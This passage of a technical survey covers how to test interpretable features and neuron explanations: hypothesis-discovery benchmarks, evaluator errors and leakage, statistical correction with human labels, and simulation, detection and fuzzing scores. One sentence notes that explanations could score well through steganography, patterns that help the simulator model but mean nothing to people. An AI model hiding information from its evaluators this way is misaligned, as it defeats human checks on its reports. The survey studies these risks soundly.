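| BERTopic | 0.48 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 0.15 / 0.69 | 0.16 / 0.77 | 0.32 / 0.74 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.64 | 0.25 / 0.70 |

With 15 topics, Zhong and colleagues' method had almost as high an AUROC for predicting the label as BERTopic, but its F1 for recovering the topics was less than half of BERTopic's. Judged by AUROC alone, the two sets of features would have seemed about equally good.

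HypotheSAEs recovered two of the five Wikipedia topics exactly. Its other three descriptions were slightly too narrow or too broad, such as roads in New York State instead of the Northeast, or historical battles instead of battles since 1800.

Zhong and colleagues' method did much worse here than in their own tests, perhaps because one yes-or-no label for several rare topics gives it little information. Movva and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, although they allowed the other methods up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own method.

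HypotheSAEs was also applied to headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, where nobody knows the true features. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant predictors on held-out data, compared with at most 24 for any other method. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but partly with features such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which restate the rating. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while Zhong and colleagues' method took 15 hours and cost about $70, even though it was run on fewer speeches.

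*Position* (2025) cites these results to argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for other variables the researcher names. This could expose a feature that is only a proxy for another variable, provided the researcher already suspects that variable and the two don't coincide completely.

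### Comparing cover letters in pairs

In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) observe that an LLM overlooks things when it reads a whole data set at once. They instead show it two items at a time and ask how the items differ and which has more of each quality. A second LLM call groups the answers into a shared list of features. They then record, for every pair and feature, whether the LLM mentioned the feature and, if so, which item it rated higher.

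A statistical choice model works backwards from this record to a score for each item on each feature. Let Δ be the score of the item shown first minus that of the other item, and let σ be the conversion from log-odds to probability used in the bank's loan model. The model assumes that

P(the LLM mentions the feature) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(the first item wins, if the LLM mentions the feature) = σ(Δ + β)

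The term log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the difference, whichever item is ahead. The parameter γ accounts for features that the LLM mentions unusually often or rarely, and β accounts for any tendency to favour the item shown first. With γ = −2 and β = 0.2, the LLM mentions experience 21 percent of the time when two letters show equal experience. When the first letter is 3 points ahead, the LLM mentions experience 73 percent of the time, and in 96 percent of those cases it names the first letter as stronger. Not mentioning a feature is therefore evidence that the items are similar on that feature. The model also estimates how reliable the scores for each feature are, and the program drops features whose scores are too uncertain.

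For the recovery test, Arnaudo and colleagues had LLMs write 200 cover letters for a security engineering job at Google. They planted 18 properties in the letters, including years of experience, knowledge of Python and involvement in open-source projects. Sixteen were targets and two were controls. They counted a target as tracked if the letters' scores on some discovered feature correlated strongly enough with it. They also checked whether the feature's name was close in meaning to the target.

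The pairwise method tracked all 16 targets under suitable names. GPT-5.4, which read all the letters at once and proposed features for a cheaper model to score, tracked 13. Each method produced 21 features, and 16 of the pairwise method's features and 13 of GPT-5.4's tracked exactly one target. The pairwise method cost $3.45 and the GPT-5.4 method $0.26. Spending about as much as the pairwise method on repeated scoring of GPT-5.4's features still left its total at 13, so GPT-5.4 had failed to propose features for the other three targets.

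Most of the improvement seems to come from the comparisons rather than the choice model. The features found through the comparisons also tracked all 16 targets when LLMs scored them repeatedly, but this cost nearly twice as much. The choice model mainly made the list of features cleaner. Without it and its filter, the list had 32 features, and only 14 of them tracked a single target. The proof that the model's estimates approach the true scores covers only a single feature and assumes that every pair is compared, whereas the experiments compared only some pairs.

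The main figures come from one set of letters, whose properties were almost uncorrelated by design. The test also involved no hiring decisions, so it shows that the method can find how letters differ, but not that it can identify which differences decided an outcome.

### Describing hidden functions

An earlier benchmark, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), tested LLMs on functions instead of features. It contained more than 2,000 functions, including formulas, operations on strings of letters and associations between words. An LLM could run each function on inputs it chose but couldn't see the code. It then had to describe the function in words or write a program that did the same thing. The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately.

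It often missed exceptions that affect only a small part of the inputs. For example, one function returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, where it returns "undefined". Functions that combine two operations were usually harder than functions with only one. The LLMs also tended to start by testing common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds only to spiders or to *The New York Times*. When Schwettmann and colleagues supplied some relevant words at the start, GPT-4's success rate on functions that detect a concept rose from 56 to 89 percent.

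The results also depended heavily on how success was measured. GPT-4's code reproduced only 23 percent of the string functions exactly, but its descriptions in words passed 82 percent of the tests, in which another model used the description to pick the right example out of three. A vague description can pass such a test. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current LLMs, but any method that tries only typical inputs will still have difficulty finding rare exceptions.

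For a Stanford course project, *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang trained a small LLM to do this kind of probing. It had five turns to choose inputs, look at the outputs and write a Python program. Training on 96 programs raised its mean pass rate on 11 others from 0.28 to 0.61, counting the best of its five turns. For a program that converts marks to grades, models tended to find the right structure but the wrong thresholds, such as 90 instead of 93 for an A. Tey and Jiang hid the original names, but several of the 11 programs were standard exercises, such as rock-paper-scissors, that the model had probably seen in its earlier training.

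### Tables with decoys

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) comes closest to the problem of the reminder letter. Its benchmark has 15 simulated tables with a total of 351 planted mechanisms. Each table has 53 to 65 columns and at least a million rows. In one mechanism, a gap of more than 47 days since the last purchase raises the probability of losing a customer by six percentage points. The tables also contain decoys, which can correlate with the real causes but have no effect on the outcome.

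To check a proposed mechanism, the evaluator changes the variable in the simulation, recalculates everything that depends on it, and measures the effect on the outcome. In the loan example, deleting the reminder letters would leave the number of defaults unchanged. A proposal must also give the size of the effect to within 10 percent.

The best method, HypAgent, uses an LLM to propose mechanisms and tests them on the data. After accepting one, it subtracts what that mechanism explains and searches the remainder, so strong effects don't hide weaker ones. It recovered 51 percent of the planted mechanisms, and 47 percent of its distinct proposals were correct. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 39 and 31 percent on the same two measures. A method that only looked for correlations recovered about 1 percent of the mechanisms.

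HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms. In 119 of these cases, it found a relevant variable but got either the form of the relationship (87 cases) or the size of the effect (32 cases) wrong. A feature can therefore include the right variable and still be wrong about its effect, like the grading program with the wrong threshold.

### Rules that are easy to guess

Recovery rates may overstate how well these methods work on real data, because the planted rules are usually ones that an LLM would readily think of. The hidden topics were ordinary categories such as schools and films, and most people could name half of the properties planted in the cover letters without reading a letter. In the tables with decoys, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms, and the LLM-based methods all used a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. An LLM that couldn't run code to test its ideas on the data still recovered 33 percent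 of the mechanisms. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) adds that synthetic tests simplify real scientific observations, and builds its own tasks from published research data instead.

Results on real data are less impressive. Arnaudo and colleagues also applied their method to a Reddit forum where people say which replies changed their minds. Predictions based on its 29 features identified the more persuasive of two replies 62.6 percent of the time. Accuracy was 61.3 percent with sixteen features that GPT-5.4 wrote from a short description of the task, without seeing any debates, and 59.3 percent with reply length alone. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three points. The features may still describe real causes of persuasion, but the data cannot confirm this.

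An experimenter could measure how much guessing contributes to a recovery rate by giving the writer model only the task description, asking it for features, and counting how many of the planted ones it names. She could also plant rules that contradict an LLM's prior knowledge, such as making late payers less likely to default. A method could recover such a rule only by learning it from the data.

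## Checks of whether a feature measures what its description says

Researchers who plant the true features in a data set can check whether a method found them. A bank has no list of true features for its real loan files. Its staff can read the predicate "mentions a late payment", but the evaluator model's output determines which files get a 1, or the code's output does if the feature is programmatic. The description is useful only if it matches those values.

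### How evaluator errors change a weight

Suppose that half of the bank's files mention a late payment, and that 30 percent of the applicants in those files default, compared with 10 percent of the others. The evaluator gives a wrong answer for a random 10 percent of files. Of the files with a value of 1, 90 percent really mention a late payment, so this group has a default rate of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 percent. The group with a value of 0 has a default rate of 12 percent. The measured difference is 16 percentage points, which is 80 percent of the true difference of 20.

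The measured difference shrinks more when a feature is rare. If only a tenth of the files mention a late payment, half of the files that the same evaluator marks with a 1 don't mention it, and the measured difference falls to about 49 percent of the true difference. If the model also contains a correlated feature, such as "mentions a reminder letter", some of the missing weight can shift to that feature.

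Errors that depend on the outcome can create an association where none exists. Suppose that half of the applicants default, and that the predicate "avoids a direct question" is true of half of those who default and half of those who don't, so it is unrelated to default. If the evaluator assigns a value of 1 to 60 percent of the applicants who default and 40 percent of the others, then 60 percent of the applicants with a value of 1 default, compared with 40 percent of those with a value of 0. A logistic regression gives the feature a weight of about 0.81, although the correct weight is zero.

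This evaluator may also be right about 90 percent of the files, if it wrongly answers yes for 10 percent of the defaulters and wrongly answers no for 10 percent of the others. Its accuracy would then be the same as in the first example, where the errors only weakened a real effect. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) warns that errors can cause substantial bias even when accuracy is above 90 percent, because they tend to be related to other variables in the analysis.

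In a clinical example from *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), an LLM looks for adverse events in patient records. The LLM's errors distort the analysis unless its error rate is the same for patients with and without the event, for treated and untreated patients, and for long and short hospital stays. Different LLMs make different errors, so switching LLMs can change the size and even the direction of the bias.

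Anyone who checks an evaluator should compare its error rates across outcomes. This takes more labels than measuring overall accuracy. With 50 hand-checked files per outcome and an error rate of 10 percent, each rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

The evaluator that outputs "yes" more often for defaulters shows leakage, because its values carry information about default that isn't part of the predicate's meaning. Researchers first studied leakage in concept bottlenecks for images, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of bottlenecks that learn from labelled concepts.

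Margeloiu demonstrated this with the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. Each bottleneck in this experiment contained only one clinical quantity instead of all ten. For comparison, another model predicted the arthritis grade from the radiologists' own value for that quantity. A bottleneck that passes on only the quantity shouldn't do much better than that model.

| How the model gets the single quantity | Error in the grade (RMSE), lowest to highest of the ten quantities |
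|---|---|
| Radiologists' value | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Network trained on the quantity first, predictor afterwards | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| Network and predictor trained together | 0.44 to 0.50 |

With joint training, a bottleneck with one quantity was almost as accurate as one with all ten, which had an error of 0.42. Joint training rewards the first network for anything that helps predict the grade, so the network can add information about the grade to a number that a reader thinks is, for example, the size of a bone spur.

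Margeloiu considered the two-stage version similar to the model with the true values, because its first network learns nothing about the grade. But its error was slightly lower for nine of the ten quantities and equal for the other. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that information can leak even with two-stage training.

One experiment used the MNIST digits without the fours and fives, with equal numbers of odd and even digits. The first network was trained on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", both false for every remaining image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two probabilities. With the true concept values, it could only have guessed, with 50 percent accuracy, but it got 69 percent right.

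It could do this because the first network output a probability, such as 0.02 or 0.0004, rather than a plain "no". The probability depends on how much a digit resembles a four, so it carries information about the digit's shape. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also links leakage to such graded values, called soft labels.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues created a synthetic data set in which the answer depends on three unrelated concepts, and gave a jointly trained bottleneck only two of them. A network that received the true values of these two had an AUROC of 0.875, while the bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two values had come to carry some information about the missing concept. Adding an unnamed value to hold the missing information didn't reliably prevent leakage. In a separate test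 on digits, neither did training the values to be uncorrelated.

A reader may think a feature matters when it doesn't. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from sensor data. The model's estimated probability of "increased tremors" could predict the disease well even if tremors don't, because the estimate may contain other information from the data.

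Margeloiu also looked at which parts of a photograph influenced each concept value. The value for a bird's wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the value for leg colour didn't depend on the leg. This evidence is weaker than the one-quantity experiment because, as Margeloiu acknowledges, the tools that highlight influential pixels may not suit concept bottlenecks.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem of values containing information beyond their concepts to the training objective, which rewards a value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. The paper adds a penalty for this extra information.

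### When the evaluator guesses the answer

An LLM evaluator isn't trained together with the predictor, but it can still leak information because it usually reads the whole input before judging a predicate. Suppose a loan file describes two bankruptcies and a lost job, and the predicate is "gives a vague account of income". The evaluator may see the applicant as a bad risk and judge a borderline account vague when it would have judged the same account clear in a better file. The feature value then partly reflects the evaluator's guess about whether the applicant will default.

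A feature can more easily measure something other than what its description says when the predicate is vague than when it is concrete. A threshold such as "more than three credit inquiries" leaves very little room for a mismatch, although an LLM can still misread the number.

Yes-or-no values limit how much information can leak through one feature. A probability can rank thousands of applicants from best to worst, while a 0 or a 1 can only divide them into two groups. In the CHiLL experiments on hospital notes, probabilities gave better predictions than rounded answers. Some of that gain may have come from capturing uncertainty about ambiguous notes and some from leakage, but the accuracy scores don't show how much came from each.

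Mahinpei and colleagues compared the two kinds of values using meaningless concepts. Each concept was a random dividing line through the space of possible images, and the task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The middle column shows that many meaningless features can together predict well, so good predictions aren't evidence that the features are sensible. It doesn't show that yes-or-no values can also carry more information than intended, as the paper concludes, because a value that correctly reports which side of a line an image is on carries no information beyond its stated meaning.

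Small leaks can also add up across features. Suppose ten predicates are unrelated to default, but the evaluator answers yes to each one for 60 percent of defaulters and 40 percent of non-defaulters. If its answers are otherwise independent, a majority vote of the ten answers will predict default correctly about 73 percent of the time.

In the method of Butler and colleagues, the evaluator judges all ten predicates in one call. The prompt doesn't state the prediction task, but ten predicates about debts and missed payments make it easy to guess. An LLM also writes its answers one after another, so an early answer can influence a later one. Judging each predicate in a separate call would remove that influence and give the evaluator fewer hints about the task, but it would take about ten times as many calls. The evaluator could also still form an impression of the applicant, since it would read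 the whole file each time.

A bank could test for leakage directly by editing files. It could take files without any late payment, add a bankruptcy to each, and ask the evaluator again whether the file mentions a late payment. If the answer often changes to yes, the evaluator is responding to something outside the predicate. The bank could also show the evaluator only the payment records and check whether its answers stay the same.

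### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to a bottleneck when a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) labels the concepts instead of people, in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They compared five designs on three image datasets that also had human labels. One design learned from the human labels, and the other four used labels or similarity scores from models that relate images to text. All five used the same list of concepts, so the choice of concepts could not explain the differences between them.

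The quality of the machine labels varied widely between sets of images. For the bird photographs, the model Grounding DINO had an average precision of 97 percent and a recall of 90 percent. For photographs of celebrities, the best model, LLaVA, had a precision of 69 percent and a recall of 67 percent. For simple computer-generated shapes, no model had a precision above 32 percent. Debole and colleagues suspect that these artificial images were too unlike the models' training images, since the models must be able to recognise colours and shapes.

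To measure leakage, they sorted the concepts from least to most related to the answer. They then fitted classifiers to the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with the bottleneck's values and once with the human labels. The leakage score is the average advantage of the bottleneck's values over the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table also gives the F1 for the task (predicting a celebrity's gender or a bird's species) and the average AUROC for the concepts.

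| Source of concept labels | Celebrities: task F1 / concept AUROC / leakage | Birds: task F1 / concept AUROC / leakage |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| CLIP (*Language in a Bottle*) | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| CLIP (label-free bottleneck) | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

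On the celebrities, all four designs with machine labels predicted gender at least as well as the one with human labels, even though their concept values were much worse. A model could predict gender almost perfectly and still be wrong about who wears a necktie. Several of the AUROC scores are far below 0.5, the usual score for guessing. The paper doesn't explain this, so the scores are safer for comparing the designs than for judging how bad any one is.

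Machine labels didn't always increase leakage. On the birds, the bottleneck with human labels leaked the most. On the artificial shapes, the Grounding DINO version had a leakage score of only 0.06, but its predictions were close to guesses, so the score was probably low because its values contained little information of any kind.

The labelling models in this study were fairly small. Larger ones might do better, but Debole and colleagues note that larger models would cost much more to run.

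### False conclusions from LLM annotations

Social scientists use LLM annotations much as a readable model uses feature values. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in these annotations lead to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks with existing human labels, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They then produced 13 million labels using 18 LLMs and several prompts per task.

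They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression on the human labels and one on the labels from each combination of LLM and prompt, and checked whether the results agreed.

With GPT-4o's labels, the regression found a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32 percent of the time and reversed it 4 percent of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for these two kinds of hypotheses, which gives 31 percent for GPT-4o. The smallest LLMs were wrong about 50 percent of the time, hardly better than random labels at 53 percent.

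High-quality annotations could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 93 percent did so half the time. Agreement among human annotators didn't predict which tasks were safe from such errors. When GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a difference, the estimated size of that difference was within 10 percent of the true size in only 2.7 percent of cases.

These figures need some caution, partly because the human labels are a sample, and a result that barely reaches significance can flip if a few labels change. Error rates approached 70 percent near the usual threshold of p = 0.05, although they remained substantial further from it. The LLM also labelled the outcome of each regression, whereas in a readable model it labels the inputs. Egami and Shin show that labelling errors in either can bias a regression. The LLMs are no longer the newest, but greater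 size had brought diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for one family of models by only 5 points.

It was also easy to get a false result on purpose. For 94 percent of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of LLM and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Someone who rewords a predicate until its weight has the expected sign is doing much the same thing, perhaps without noticing. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

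### Code that computes less than its name claims

A programmatic feature gives consistent values and doesn't rely on an evaluator that the rest of the file could influence. But its name and documentation can still be wrong, since neither affects what the function computes. In the model for land birds and water birds, for instance, GPT-5-mini documented a count of green pixels as a sign of vegetation.

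During training, the F2 method of Poesia and Sampaio checks only that a function runs properly and how much it helps the random forest, so a function with misleading documentation can get a high rating.

Reading the code is the most direct check, but readers tend to see what the name leads them to expect. Test inputs are more reliable, especially counterexamples, for which the name and the code should give different answers. For a function called `vegetation` that returns the share of green pixels, a tester might try these pictures:

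| Test picture | What the name promises | What the code returns |
|---|---|---|
| Summer meadow | high | high |
| Forest in autumn | high | low |
| Green parrot on a beach | low | high |
| Bare rock | low | low |

The function returns the correct values for the meadow and the rock, so only the forest and the parrot show that it measures colour. The function `days_late` from the first example of a credit file would fail a similar test, because a bill the applicant never paid adds nothing to its total.

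Testers can also check a feature without knowing its correct value by changing an input in a way that should have a known effect. If an applicant pays a late bill another week later, `days_late` should rise by seven, and if the payments appear in a different order, it should stay the same.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a feature's description is right for every input. In the FIND experiments on hidden functions, the LLM agents often missed exceptions that affected only a few inputs, and human testers who try only typical cases will miss them too. If one LLM writes both the function and its tests, it may repeat a misunderstanding in both.

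A mismatch is easier to fix in code than in a natural-language predicate. Renaming the function `green_share` makes the description true without changing any predictions. Rewording a predicate can change its values, so the bank would have to check them again.

### Correcting estimates with human labels

Statisticians can correct an estimate for an evaluator's errors even when they can't remove the errors themselves. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) and prediction-powered inference (PPI) do this by combining LLM labels for all the inputs with human labels for a small sample.

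Suppose an LLM marks 30 percent of 10,000 loan files as mentioning a late payment. To check this estimate, loan officers read a random sample of 200 files and find a late payment mentioned in 50 of them. The LLM had marked 62 of the 200, with 16 false positives and 4 false negatives. It therefore overestimated the share in the sample by 6 percentage points, and subtracting these from 30 percent gives a corrected estimate of 24 percent for all the files.

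DSL does this file by file. Each file gets the value

LLM label + (human label − LLM label) / π

where π is the probability that the file was in the human sample, here 0.02. Files that nobody checked keep the LLM label. Each error that the officers find counts 50 times, because it stands for the errors in 50 files. For a regression weight, the method applies the same adjustment to each file's contribution to the equations that determine the weights.

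According to Egami and Shin, the great advantage of the correction is that it needs no assumptions about the LLM's errors, which can be frequent and depend on the outcome. But the human labels have to be right, and the researchers must control how they choose the sample. The correction can fail if the officers check only the files that look difficult, without known probabilities of selection. If the officers misjudge forged payslips, the correction will reproduce their mistakes.

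The correction also raises the standard error. It is about 2.2 points for the corrected estimate of 24 percent, compared with 0.5 if one wrongly treats the 10,000 LLM labels as exact. The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 25 percent with a standard error of 3.1 points. In this example, adding the LLM labels reduces the standard error about as much as adding 170 human labels would.

Labels from a less accurate LLM can make the estimate worse. If the LLM mislabeled 60 of the 200 files, equally often in each direction, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 3.9 points, and the officers would do better to ignore the LLM. Some methods therefore use the sample to set how much weight the LLM labels get.

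This may help explain why studies disagree about the benefits of correction. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), expert labels for 5 to 10 percent of a collection are enough to remove bias and improve precision. Correction worked less well in tests by Baumann and colleagues. Mixing human and LLM labels without correction produced false positives in 30 to 38 percent of cases. DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, greatly reduced this rate, and confidence-driven inference reached the intended 5 percent with 100 human labels. But both methods missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by 60 percentage points in some settings. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, with an overall error rate of about 20 percent.

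Graded labels may make the correction more efficient. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) keeps the LLM's probabilities instead of only its most likely answer, and finds that this affects the precision of the corrected estimates. The extra information is less risky here than in a concept bottleneck because the human labels correct for any bias it introduces. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages for both methods, ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

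Egami and Shin propose a method for cases in which human labels are too expensive. It uses at least three imperfect sets of labels, for example from different LLMs, and estimates their error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. The LLMs may be wrong together, so a majority vote wouldn't be enough. The method instead assumes that their errors are independent among texts with the same true label and the same measurable properties, such as difficulty. With more than three sets of labels, researchers can partly test this assumption. The assumption fails if the LLMs share a misunderstanding that those properties don't capture.

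All of these methods correct an estimate about a whole collection of files. The bank can use them to estimate how strongly late payments are associated with default, but not to find which applicants have the wrong feature value. Someone still has to open an applicant's file to correct the evaluator's misreading of it. The corrected weight may also predict worse than the original if the bank combines it with the evaluator's uncorrected answers, because the original weight was fitted to those answers, including their errors.

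## Tests of descriptions and programs that explain parts of a neural network

A false description of a neuron has no visible effect on the network, so researchers have to test a description by using it to predict what the network does and checking the prediction. They can predict when the neuron is active, how it changes the model's output, or what happens when something built from the description replaces the neuron.

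### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, worked on GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron has an activation for every token. Their procedure has three steps:

1. They run many texts through the target model and pick out those that activate a given neuron most strongly. The explainer model, GPT-4, reads these texts with the activation of each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
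2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives the description and a text without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 6 on the words "The payment was late again". If the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, the correlation is 0.95. If a vaguer description leads it to predict 10 for "payment" as well, the correlation drops to 0.63. Doubling all the predictions would not change the correlation, so the simulator has to match the pattern of the activations but not their overall scale.

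The choice of test texts affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so random texts often contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore mixed texts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to its announcement, more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. The method worked less well on larger target models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

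One reason for the low scores is that polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short phrase can cover. Bills and colleagues therefore also looked for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that were easier to describe. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the simulator's predictions. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that this raised the average score in layer 10 from 0.147 to 0.718. But because the search adjusts the direction to fit its description, a high score doesn't show that the network itself uses that direction.

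Descriptions could also score highly through steganography, by containing patterns that help the simulator but mean nothing to a person. Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people to compare descriptions, and people preferred those with higher scores.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own methods, which replace simulation with two simpler tasks called detection and fuzzing, would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

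In detection, an LLM reads the description and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI drew five activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so that weak activations counted too, and added 20 random passages that don't activate it. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages that the LLM recognises and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. An LLM that always answers yes scores 50 percent.

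Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. Every passage activates the feature and has some tokens marked. In five of every seven passages, the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature, and in the other two they are not. The LLM uses the description to decide which passages are marked correctly.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation. Detection has the same weakness, because random passages seldom contain "stop" in another context. Fuzzing doesn't help much, since the correct marks are on "stop". All three scores therefore fall more readily when a description misses activating texts than when it covers too many texts that don't activate the feature.

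*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests comparing fuzzing and detection scores. A description that names the right tokens but leaves out the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. The paper also finds that fuzzing correlates with simulation more closely than the other scores do. SAE activations are mostly zero, so simulation and fuzzing both mainly require finding the few tokens where they aren't.

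In EleutherAI's tests, the average of detection and fuzzing had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. When the researchers inspected individual features, they found that the LLM rejected almost none of the passages with wrong marks, even though those marks were on random tokens. When they asked an LLM to write ten new texts to fit each description, the texts for a significant fraction of descriptions didn't activate the feature. The LLM that wrote the texts may have been too weak, or the descriptions may have left out essential context.

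### One feature, several scores

A score is useful for judging a single feature only if it stays about the same when someone repeats the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) changed one part of the procedure at a time and scored the same features again. It used SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 per experiment. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. This share is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and about 0 if a feature's score in one run gives no information about its score in the next.

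| What changed | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) | Fuzzing (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

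Detection scores change little when the explainer or the wording changes, and van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score and advise against relying on fuzzing alone. But simulation, detection and fuzzing scores are all unreliable when the test uses a different random draw of texts, though fuzzing is slightly more reliable than the other two. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

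Scores can legitimately depend on the collection of texts. For example, a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain why the scores also changed between two collections of ordinary web text.

Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four collections, although the scores of individual features changed a lot from one collection to another. Someone checking whether a particular label is right, for instance because it concerns deception, therefore can't rely on a single test.

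### Testing descriptions beyond the top examples

Even a stable score could overstate how well a description fits a neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description, and the researchers put them into sentences to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description.

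On average, the neurons responded to 64 percent of the phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50 percent of the tokens that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another.

A description with these errors can still get a high simulation score. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and a description that says it responds to both "2000" and "2001", so half of the description is wrong. The simulation score came from ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 percent. In the other 99.5 percent of tests, the false half of the description does not lower the score.

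Huang and colleagues used a strict standard, counting any activation above zero as a response. GPT-4 had written the descriptions from the strongest activations, so some of the missed tokens may be weak responses it was never shown. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the simulation score and their own measure, but every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any relationship hard to detect.

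Their other test checks whether the network uses the neuron in the way the description suggests. GPT-2 normally completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. While GPT-2 processes this prompt, the experimenter sets a neuron labelled "years" to the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year for this task, the answer should change to 2001.

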